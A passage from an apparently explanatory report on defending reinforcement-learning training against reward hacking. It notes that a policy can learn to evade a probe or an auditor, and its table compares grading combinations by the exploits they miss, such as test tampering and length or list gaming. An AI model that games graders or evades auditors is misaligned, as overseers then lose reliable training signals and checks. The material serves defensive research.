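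Another risk is that a policy could learn to evade the auditor, as one did with Wong and colleagues' probe. The auditor has an advantage over the probe because it uses the activations of a fixed reward model, which the policy can influence only by writing different text. Training directly changed the activations that the probe used. But a frozen auditor can still have gaps that the hacker didn't find.

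### What each combination removes and adds

| Combination | Error it reduces | Error it adds or leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graders must both approve | False positives that only one grader makes | Rejects more good responses and still accepts shared false positives | Follows from the arithmetic, but the benefit in training depends on the graders |
| Either grader may approve | False negatives that only one grader makes | Accepts anything that fools either grader | Moderate: Huang and colleagues saw both higher accuracy and a collapse |
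| Panel of judges | Mistakes peculiar to one judge | Keeps shared errors and can do worse than the best judge | Good for fixed items, indirect for training |
| Ensemble of reward models | Overestimates by individual models | Keeps shared exploits, such as lists and long answers | Strong for a partial benefit: several studies, including training runs |
| HERO | Lack of a signal when the rule gives every answer the same verdict | Lets reward-model errors affect the ranking among rejected answers | Moderate for accuracy on two starting models, none for resistance to gaming |
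| Unit tests with a judge's penalty | Some test tampering | Flags some honest code and gives the policy a new target | Moderate: ten runs per setting, but one small policy and one coding exploit |
| Reward model with an auditor | Exploits like those the hacker found | Discounts genuine responses slightly and misses many unfamiliar exploits | Promising: three models and three kinds of exploit, but only one study |
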